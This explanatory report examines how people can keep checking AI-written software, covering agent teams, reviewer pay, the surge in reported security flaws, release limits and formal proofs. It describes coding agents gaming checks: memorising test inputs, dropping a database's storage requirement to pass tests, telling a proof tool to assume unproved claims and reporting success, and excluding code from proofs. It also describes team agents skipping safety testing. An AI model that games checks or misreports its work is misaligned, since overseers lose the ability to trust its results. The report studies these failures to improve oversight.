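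Greater ability did not always make the problem worse. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that results from testing a model alone, or a team on one task, will apply to other teams and tasks.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it was missing sick patients, or try to fix it. Each programmer tended to stick to its own part. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. This may be an overestimate, because the researchers used another AI model to label the agents' behaviour and told it how each run had turned out. In the news job, the same behaviour explained much less of the gap.

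Telling the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write down the safety goals at the start and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it. In the sepsis job, the share of cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher with this setup than with ordinary teams.

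All the teams used Claude models, and in both programming jobs the agents had to choose between safety and another goal. The gap may be smaller when the goals don't conflict. But the same problem could affect a set of monitors where one reads commands, another reads code and a third checks for leaks. If none of them is responsible for the result, each might approve its own part of a change that is harmful as a whole.

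### Paying people to stay alert

Companies often plan to keep a person watching in case the automatic checks fail. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. When errors are rare, a reviewer does a lot of work to find few of them, so companies have to pay more to make the work worth doing. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

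Suppose it costs a reviewer $1 of effort to check an item, and a check always reveals an error if there is one. The company can't see whether she checks, so it pays her a reward for each item that turns out to be correct. The reward has to satisfy this condition:

reward ≥ cost of checking ÷ AI's error rate

The reward has to be at least $10 if the AI is wrong one time in 10, and at least $1,000 if it is wrong one time in 1,000. The company pays the reward on nearly every item, because the AI gets nearly all of them right whether or not anyone checks.

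Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Whenever pay depends only on how many final answers are correct, the cost of keeping people alert grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. More complicated pay schemes might slow this growth, but they can't stop it.

Bastani and Cachon note that a company might reasonably respond by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or even by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The second choice could easily let more errors through. Over 1,000 items, an unchecked AI that is wrong one time in 1,000 lets through one error, while an AI that is wrong one time in 10 lets through ten, even if people catch 90% of its errors. Losing people's attention matters most when even one error in 1,000 is too many.

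Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. If one item in 20 contains a planted error and catching it earns $20, checking is worth an average of $1 per item to the reviewer, however good the AI is. This costs the company about $1 per item on average, plus the time reviewers spend on planted items. Paying only for real errors may not keep a reviewer's attention, because if the AI were wrong one time in 1,000, a reviewer who checks 50 items a day would wait about 20 working days between errors.

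Another approach is to give people fewer cases to review. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI gives them a confident answer. The best policy in the study was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. For coding agents, this policy would give developers fewer prompts and more reason to read each one.

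Referring uncertain cases to a person works only if the monitor has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. Auto mode's classifier often correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. If its confidence in that result was high, no one would have received the case. Companies would therefore still need to plant dangerous actions among the ones the monitor approves by itself, and use the results to decide which kinds of action should go back to a person.

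## Does faster discovery of security flaws outrun a growing attack surface?

AI has made security flaws much easier to find, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone confirms it, fixes it and gets the fix to them. People still do most of that work. Meanwhile, developers keep adding code and connections that introduce new flaws.

The usual measure of known flaws is the number of CVE records, the numbered entries in a public list that security teams worldwide use. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year by November 13, 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching caused most of the rise.

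Microsoft's figures rose even faster. Its monthly security releases covered about 100 flaws on average before June. The October release covered 1,415, according to counts from Talos, Cisco's security research unit, reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

More CVE records don't necessarily mean worse software, because many of these flaws had existed for years before anyone looked for them. The count also depends on who reports what. Epoch AI (2026) gives the example of Linux, whose developers gained the right to issue their own CVE records in 2024 and then issued them for thousands of bug fixes.

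### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed stable. At a stable share, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number of recorded flaws doubles. On CVE.ICU's total for 2025, 1.4% is about 670 flaws. On VulnCheck's count for 2026, with almost seven weeks of the year left, it is about 1,400.

The rise is smaller in other measures from Hinton, Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026), and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*.

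| Measure | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all recorded flaws that attackers exploit (VulnCheck) | About 1.4% | None, which implies twice as many flaws |
| Newly published flaws that attackers exploited (Google) | 141 in eight months | 127 in all of 2025, so 66% more a month |
| Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws (Talos) | Not given | Up 37% |
| Flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication (VulnCheck) | About 200 in the first half | Almost none |

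The 1.4% figure is the hardest to interpret. A flaw may be added to a list of exploited flaws years after its CVE record appeared, and the number of records has grown partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue them. For these reasons, the tracking site Zero Day Clock never divides one count by the other. The number of exploited flaws has probably risen in 2026, but not doubled.

Security teams still have twice as many flaws to sort through. Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 of the year's recorded flaws and attackers will use 14 of them. The company doesn't know which 14. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises against relying on severity scores alone. Teams also need to know whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, and how much a break-in would hurt the business. A program can look up the first, but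 the other two require knowledge of the company.

### From finding to fixing

A developer introduces a flaw, usually by accident. Someone finds it and reports it to the software's maintainers, who confirm it and release a fix. Users then have to install the new version.

AI has sped up the early stages most. It writes more code, which can introduce more flaws, and it searches code quickly. It also helps researchers report flaws. Building a demonstration that triggers a flaw used to be hard work, but now it takes "just a prompt or two", according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations.

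The best public figures on the later stages come from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. Its public dashboard shows these totals as of November 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude finds a possible flaw | 37,966 |
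| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers respond | 3,635 |
| The maintainers release a fix | 629 |

The fourth row includes 3,225 flaws that Anthropic reported without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for all findings. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" and says limited capacity has so far kept it from reporting many confirmed flaws. The dashboard can't show how many users have installed the 629 fixes. It also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find with Mythos in their own products and fix quietly.

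VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the public register behind the dashboard. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. Anthropic had not answered his request for comment by publication.

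KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic counts 629 fixed flaws and VulnCheck counts only 217. Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck includes only those whose ledger entry has the status "fixed". Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the flaws they know about by Anthropic's count, and about 4% by VulnCheck's. VulnCheck also compares its 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which is unfair to maintainers because they have never heard about most of them.

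Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog is growing. By May 22, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97 of them, according to the dashboard figures Coopersmith (2026) posted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The fixed share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported but unfixed flaws has tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At the average pace since May, about 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them. The pace may improve, because many of the reports are recent and Anthropic notes that patches take a long time to create. Maintainers will also decide that some of the flaws don't need fixing.

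Searching for flaws with AI can cost far less than checking the findings, which helps explain the backlog. In the October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, not counting any fixes.

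Installing a fix is often the slowest stage, and it becomes urgent once the fix is public, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements more than to discover new flaws. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies of a medical records system that began within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Yet organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to a Moody's finding that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Faster discovery could temporarily increase the danger for anyone who updates that slowly.

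### curl's change of problem

curl used to pay people who found security flaws in it. By early 2026 it was receiving so many false AI-written reports that the payments seemed to do more harm than good. Some reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. The project stopped its bug bounty at the start of February, and curl still offers no rewards.

Report quality then improved much. Stenberg writes that false reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Ending the payments removed a reason to send junk, but better AI models were probably the main cause, since reports returned in large numbers even without payment. In October, Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in recent months and that all of them had involved AI.

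According to Stenberg's talk, each security report takes hours or days to assess, and higher-quality reports take longer. Once the team confirms a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. Stenberg (2026) recorded in his October 24 newsletter that about ten reports were arriving a day. Even at two hours each, these would take 20 hours of work a day, for a small team that also has software to write. When the team is near capacity, the backlog can grow very quickly.

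On October 26, curl began asking people to report less serious flaws publicly instead of privately. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says this doesn't reduce the work per report. He hopes more people will share the work, and accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit the flaws. The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, after a steep rise in AI-assisted submissions.

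On November 5, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on all 45.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| A bug, but not a security problem | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

An earlier count that VulnCheck cited, with 19 of 34 reports rejected, came from partway through this process.

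These results help explain why Anthropic and its critics describe the same kind of work so differently. The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), close to the 94% of findings that outside firms confirm for Anthropic. But only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. Anthropic's 94% also includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

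Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but that far too many bugs in them were labeled as vulnerabilities. The problems were more theoretical than the ones users report, and some were unlikely to cause trouble in practice. Some reports included a fix that was almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Only one report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it described. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the problems still hadn't been dealt with.

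### Can the flaws run out?

Whether all this searching makes software safer in the long run depends on whether people remove flaws faster than they add them. A simple model shows what matters:

flaws left after a year = (flaws at the start + new flaws) × (1 − share removed)

Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws. Each year developers add 400 more, and then people find and fix half of the total. The number falls to 700 after one year and 550 after two, eventually settling at 400. If AI helps developers write four times as much code with the same rate of flaws, they add 1,600 a year. The number then rises towards 1,600, even though people are removing far more flaws than before. Getting back to 400 would require removing 80% of flaws each year instead of 50%.

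A flaw counts toward the share removed only after somebody has fixed it and users have installed the patch, so a better search tool helps little if reports wait months for a fix. AI reviewers could also reduce the number of new flaws by catching them before release. However, the AI-written commits that Liu and colleagues studied added about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed.

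The debate over whether software flaws run out is much older than AI tools for finding them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether finding and patching flaws was making software measurably better. If a program has a huge number of flaws, removing one barely reduces the chance that an attacker finds another, while announcing it exposes everyone who hasn't patched. Rescorla looked at how quickly people were finding flaws in several operating systems and saw no clear sign that the flaws were running out.

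Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion a year later in *Milk or Wine*, a study of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. They separated flaws in the oldest code from those added later, and found that reports of the old ones were becoming less frequent. But finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years, even in a project known for its attention to security.

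AI could greatly speed up the discovery of security flaws. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify* reports 423 security fixes in one month, some for flaws that were 15 to 20 years old. Firefox's technical chief, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

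Firefox also shows why it is hard to know when a search is complete. Only two versions earlier, Mozilla had fixed 22 security bugs found by an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. If Mozilla had stopped there, it might have thought the browser had few security bugs left. When one tool stops finding bugs, a better one may still find more, and attackers may soon have a better one.

Stenberg suggested another test in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). If the tools are clearing flaws out of old code, the flaws that people report should get younger, until nearly all of them are recent mistakes. A project could easily track this by looking up when each flaw entered the code. But many new flaws would also bring down the average age, so it would be better to count the old flaws separately, as Ozment and Schechter did.

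People are still finding flaws in curl, although it is one of the most thoroughly examined programs in the world and its developers had already added AI code analysers and AI reviewers. Its October release came with 24 newly published vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 16 (2026), and by October 24 the team had confirmed another 13. Serious flaws may be becoming scarce, since Stenberg says new findings tend to be less serious and Anthropic's scan found nothing above low severity. But the October release also fixed a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021 (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

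Duplicate reports can also help estimate how many flaws remain. If two teams search independently and each finds 100 flaws, 50 of them the same, there are probably about 200 findable flaws in total (100 × 100 ÷ 50). If only five were the same, the estimate would be 2,000. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months, which suggests that searchers are looking in many of the same places. But people who use similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so this method will underestimate how many remain.

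Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Stenberg also thinks it will probably slow down eventually, though in October he saw no sign of that happening within several months. If they are right, maintainers' current workload is partly a temporary backlog from decades of old mistakes, though they would still have to deal with flaws in new code.

A flaw that maintainers fix before anyone exploits it is a success, so a lack of attacks doesn't show that the discovery was unimportant. VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic suggested. But attackers exploited 1.3% of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributes to AI-assisted discovery in general, about the same share as for all flaws, so there is little reason to think AI finds only harmless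 ones.

### Risks between systems

A search for flaws in code usually covers one product, and the product's owner fixes any flaws found. Connections between products can be dangerous even if each product works as its owner intended.

In August 2025, attackers stole the digital keys that Drift, Salesloft's sales chat tool, used to connect to its customers' other systems. They used these keys to copy customer records from Salesforce, where many companies store sales and support data. Google's security researchers warned companies about the thefts later that month. More than 700 organisations may have been affected, including several security companies. Some of the stolen records contained passwords and keys for other systems, so victims had to search their own support messages for anything an attacker could use next.

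Salesforce said the thefts did not result from a flaw in its platform, so searching all of its own code with the best available AI might still not have prevented them. Salesloft was responsible for protecting the keys but couldn't see what each customer had stored in Salesforce. The customers had agreed to the connection, in many cases probably years earlier, and could not inspect Salesloft's security from day to day. Each of the three could have done its own review properly without anyone considering what would happen if the keys leaked.

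Similar problems arise when one program is built on another. The program curl can use a library called Mbed TLS to encrypt data, but the library's maintainers have announced they will stop work on it in April 2027. If nobody takes over, curl may drop support for it that summer. A company whose device contains both would then have to replace the library or take over its security fixes, and might not know that the device contains either.

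AI products are adding more of these connections. Attackers have already exploited flaws in AI agents, in the gateways that link companies to AI models, and in tools that automate work across several services, according to VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026. These products are useful because they can reach many other systems, so a flaw in one product may expose every system it can reach.

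## Can systems be built so that they need less human checking?

Besides giving people better tools for checking, a company can build and run its software so that they have fewer checks to do, or so that a missed fault does less damage. It can limit how fast the software changes, contain failures, ask people to approve designs instead of code, or have a machine prove that the code is correct. Proof could save the most human work, but it requires a precise description of what the software should do, which is hard to write for most software.

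### Stopping releases when too much breaks

An error budget is the amount of failure a company decides in advance to accept. If a service is meant to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for 0.1% of every 30 days, or about 43 minutes. Developers can keep releasing changes until that budget is used up.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives Google's sample rules for an imaginary game service. If failures over the past four weeks exceed the error budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems. An outage counts for four weeks, so a single 45-minute outage could stop most releases for that long. If one incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and commit to fixing its cause.

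An error budget limits harm without anyone having to read the changes. Suppose a team has a monthly budget of about 43 minutes of outages. It releases 400 changes a month, one in 100 causes an outage, and each outage lasts 10 minutes, for a total of 40 minutes. If AI agents help the team write 1,600 changes a month with the same failure rate, it will use up the budget after about 430 changes, or roughly eight days. To release all 1,600, it would have to cut outage time per change by almost three-quarters. This gives developers who want to release more a good reason to make their changes safer.

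The budget covers only failures that somebody measures, and only after users have experienced them. A change that exposes patients' records while the service keeps running doesn't use any of it. Stopping releases also creates a backlog if agents keep writing code. A team that finishes 400 changes a week would have 1,600 waiting after four weeks, and releasing them all at once would be risky.

There seems to be no good public data on how often companies obey their own release freezes. Under Thurgood's rules, disputes go to the chief technology officer, who may be under the same commercial pressure as everyone else. At the company that tripled its pull requests, the technical chief had told engineers to double them. Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns that error budgets work only if everyone with a stake in the service has approved the target and the organisation has formally committed to using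 the budget in its decisions.

AI also makes a release freeze more disruptive, because a week without releases that used to delay 100 changes might now delay 400. A company could relieve the pressure by lowering its availability target from 99.9% to 99.5%, which would allow 216 minutes of failure a month instead of 43. Contracts make this harder. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* notes that the company's availability level is part of its customer agreements, so missing it can cost the company money and damage its reputation. Release freezes are probably most reliable where customers or regulators can penalise a company for failures, as in the aviation and nuclear industries that Cook and Rasmussen describe.

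### Making failures smaller

With gradual release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for problems before giving it to more. Suppose a new version fails completely, but only 1% of users have it and software withdraws it after 10 minutes. The total disruption is the same as six seconds of downtime for the whole service. If everyone had received the new version at once, the failure would have used up 10 of the month's 43 minutes of allowed downtime.

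Releasing a change to a small share of traffic first works best for catching obvious failures. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a new fault breaks one request in 10,000. If the new version receives 1% of traffic, the fault causes about one error a day, which automatic monitoring could easily miss.

Teams often wait for a set time at each stage of a release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect these waits to become a bottleneck at Google as the number of changes grows. They propose adaptive rollouts, in which automatic checks of the live system determine how fast a release proceeds. Adaptive rollouts could save time on most releases, but finding a rare fault still takes a lot of traffic, however quickly software analyses the results.

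Returning to the previous version becomes risky when many changes go live together, so Google wants to rely more on feature flags, switches that turn parts of a running program on or off. For example, a shop could switch off a faulty discount calculation and keep yesterday's security fix. Google also wants AI to write and release small repairs during an incident, so that engineers don't have to undo other people's work.

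Both remedies create more to check. Ten independent flags have 1,024 possible combinations, and a team is unlikely to test them all. Flags that nobody removes can leave obsolete code in place, which apparently caused Knight Capital's $465 million loss. A repair written during an outage is another change to check, and people have little time to review it. Neither remedy can recall an email or restore data that the company has no copy of.

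Companies can also limit what an agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access it needs for its task. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to have their own identities and to receive access only when they need it. If an agent used a developer's permanent credentials, one bad instruction could cause a worldwide outage. The principle also applies to connections between companies, and keys that gave less access might have reduced the thefts through Drift.

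Google also wants tools that block unsafe actions, whether a person or an agent requests them. Suppose ten groups of machines share a service's traffic and each is 80% busy. If an agent moves traffic away from one group, the other nine become 89% busy. Moving traffic away from a second group would leave the remaining eight 100% busy, so the tool would block it.

Other safeguards include dry runs, in which a tool reports what an action would do without carrying it out, and limits on how often an agent can act. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses every agent action in progress.

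Safeguards like these can keep up with growing activity because people check a tool's rules once and the tool then applies them to every request. A tool that refused to erase more than a few machines at a time would have limited the damage when Google's automation wiped a large storage system. But people still have to choose the limits, update them as the system changes, and decide what access each agent needs. They may also miss ways that permitted actions could combine to cause harm. Google has measured how much faster engineers deal with incidents when they use some AI tools, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how much harm these safeguards prevent.

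### Approving designs instead of code

Google expects line-by-line review to fail when the amount of code grows four- to tenfold, because tired reviewers will approve changes without reading them properly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to work with AI on a detailed specification and approve it before an agent writes any code. People would then review designs, intent and policies, and machines would check whether the code follows them.

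Reviewing designs instead of individual changes could save a lot of time. Suppose 400 changes implement 20 designs. Reviewing every change at half an hour each would take 200 hours, while reviewing every design at two hours each would take 40. Reviewers at Microsoft also wanted authors to explain the intent behind their changes, though as part of code review.

In Google's plan, the agent that writes the code must be separate from the agent that writes the tests or reviews the result. Otherwise, an agent that misunderstands a requirement might make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that standards for critical software already require checkers to be independent of developers, including in management and funding. It also cites research in which coding agents passed the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, in some cases because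 their code had memorised the test inputs.

Separate agents can still miss the same errors, especially if they use the same model. The design may also leave out something important. Patel and colleagues found that small differences in how code handles unusual input were a common sign of trouble for later changes. Few designs will specify what every function should do with an empty date. Tests can have similar gaps. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed the tests even though it was useless.

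Another objection is that people who approve designs will gradually lose the ability to judge them, because skills fade without practice, as Bainbridge warned. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI could therefore weaken human oversight. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may get worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The article recommends that people in such jobs regularly practise without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot.

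It does not measure how much skill people lose. It mentions flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though they had the information they needed to notice. Those results show that people trust automation too much, which can happen even if their skills are intact.

Some more direct evidence comes from programming. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When the participants later had to extend the program without an agent, they lost most of their early advantage. This shows that they learned less about one program, not that they became worse programmers. But people who approve only designs could understand every system they oversee less well for the same reason.

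Google's reply was that preserving manual skills is counterproductive if they can't scale. That is a good reason not to keep people doing routine work by hand, but the time needed for practice depends on the number of people, not the number of changes. If ten engineers each spend half a day a week working without AI, the team gives up the equivalent of one engineer, whether it makes 400 changes a week or 4,000. They could practice by diagnosing past failures, which is probably more useful than writing routine code for someone who approves designs. Protecting that time may be the harder problem, because a manager who cancels the practice will see output rise right away without seeing any immediate harm.

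### When a machine can check every step

Mathematics provides the clearest example of checking that keeps up with large amounts of AI-written work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Volunteers certified the proof as correct the next day, although one person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 17 years of full-time work to get through its 17 million lines.

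They could do this because Alpöge's proof is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. There are usually so many steps that a computer has to do the checking. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a programming language designed for this purpose.

According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers confirmed four things:

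1. The statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. It uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which experts had already examined carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof.

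*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker got through the whole proof in just over three minutes on a powerful computer, and another took almost 28 minutes.

People therefore had to verify the statement and the checkers, but did not have to read the proof. Using several checkers reduces the risk that a flaw in one of them lets a false proof through. A bug in Lean raised this concern earlier in 2026. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided the standard foundations of mathematics are consistent. The same checkers can examine the next proof, so most of this work won't need repeating.

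Checking the statement can be much harder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But this version also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The table shows how much the work of checking a statement can vary.

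| Mathematical result | What people have to check in the Lean statement |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Two lines, based on definitions that experts have already examined |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines, mostly new definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines |

The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups in the classification. The post also reports that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume that it did.

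### Proofs about software

Programmers can use the same method to prove that code meets a formal specification, a mathematically precise description of what it should do. Unlike tests, which check particular inputs, a proof covers every input that the specification allows. If a computer checks the proof, people can review the specification instead of the code. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes hypothetical specifications of about 25 lines. Even if each line took ten times as long to read as a line of code, a person could read one of these specifications in half an hour, compared with 10 hours for a 5,000-line program.

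Verified software has been rare because experts had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). AI is rapidly removing this obstacle. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof for the project, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

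These proofs apply to the compiled code, so they remain valid even if the compiler made a mistake. But they cover only certain properties, so a library proved never to crash might still give the wrong answer. For this reason, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should name the properties that someone has proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

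*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project at the German security company secunet in which AI agents wrote encryption and communication software while a proof tool checked their work. One program needed about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer to produce something similar. That is one-fortieth of the time, or perhaps one-twentieth after counting review and setting up the agents' instructions. Philipp treats this single comparison as only a rough guide.

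For most of the software, the proofs showed only that certain errors, such as reading outside the available memory, could not occur while it ran. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for creating encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, because nobody had specified the correct order. The mistake became apparent only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a separate open-source program.

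The agents also tried to avoid difficult proofs. When one could not prove some claims, it told the proof tool to assume they were true and reported success. After Philipp banned this in the instructions, agents excluded sections of code from the proof instead. Excluding code is sometimes justified, so a person still had to check the exclusions.

### Who writes the specification?

AI can also write specifications, but it has been much less reliable at this than at writing code. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real software problems and uses them to test Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. About a quarter of Claude's fixes that passed all the hidden tests still gave a wrong result for some input.

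The share of problems Claude solved rose from 85% to 95% when the researchers gave it a correct specification, but did not improve when it had to write its own. Its specifications usually failed because they covered only part of what the code was supposed to do.

The paper reports that 56% of Claude's specifications passed an audit, but also that 51% of specifications for solved problems and 92% of those for unsolved problems failed. These figures can't all describe the same set, because the overall failure rate would then be between 51% and 92%, not 44%. On either reading, roughly half of the specifications were inadequate. If people have to find and correct the bad ones, much of the work moves from reviewing code to reviewing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, also think that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck (*The proof is in the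 spec*, 2026).

Proving that software meets its specifications can be hard even when the specifications are good. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications that people had reviewed. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, met 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects within the 90-minute limit. Ten projects were not completed by any agent. Newer models would probably do better, and agents with more time might too.

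In five cases, agents replaced a complicated method with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct but less efficient. The new code met every specification, because none of them required it to be fast. People writing specifications therefore have to include requirements they would normally take for granted, such as reasonable speed.

For much deployed software, it isn't clear what a complete specification would contain. A machine can check the simple requirement that decompressing a file returns the original, but this doesn't fully specify a compression program, because one that never made any file smaller would also meet it. Keles compares databases to car engines and user interfaces to car seats, because engineers can define fairly precisely what an engine should do but have no formula for a comfortable seat.

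Specifications also go out of date. Software that Lehman called E-type, such as a hospital's booking system, has to change as the hospital does. AI can redo the proofs after each change, but someone still has to decide what the system should do now and check that the new specification matches that decision.

Proof is therefore likely to replace only part of human review for most companies. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week on review, half of it on code that it can specify completely, and proofs eliminate that half. If the amount of code quadruples, the other half will take 200 hours, so total review time will still double, not counting the time spent reading specifications.

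Companies could still get a lot of protection by using proofs where a mistake would do the most damage. A hospital may never be able to specify its whole booking system, but it could specify who may open a patient's record. The tools that refuse unsafe actions are also good candidates for proof. A rule such as "never leave the remaining machines more than 95% busy" is short and precise, and a proof that the tool always enforces it would hold no matter how many agents use the tool.
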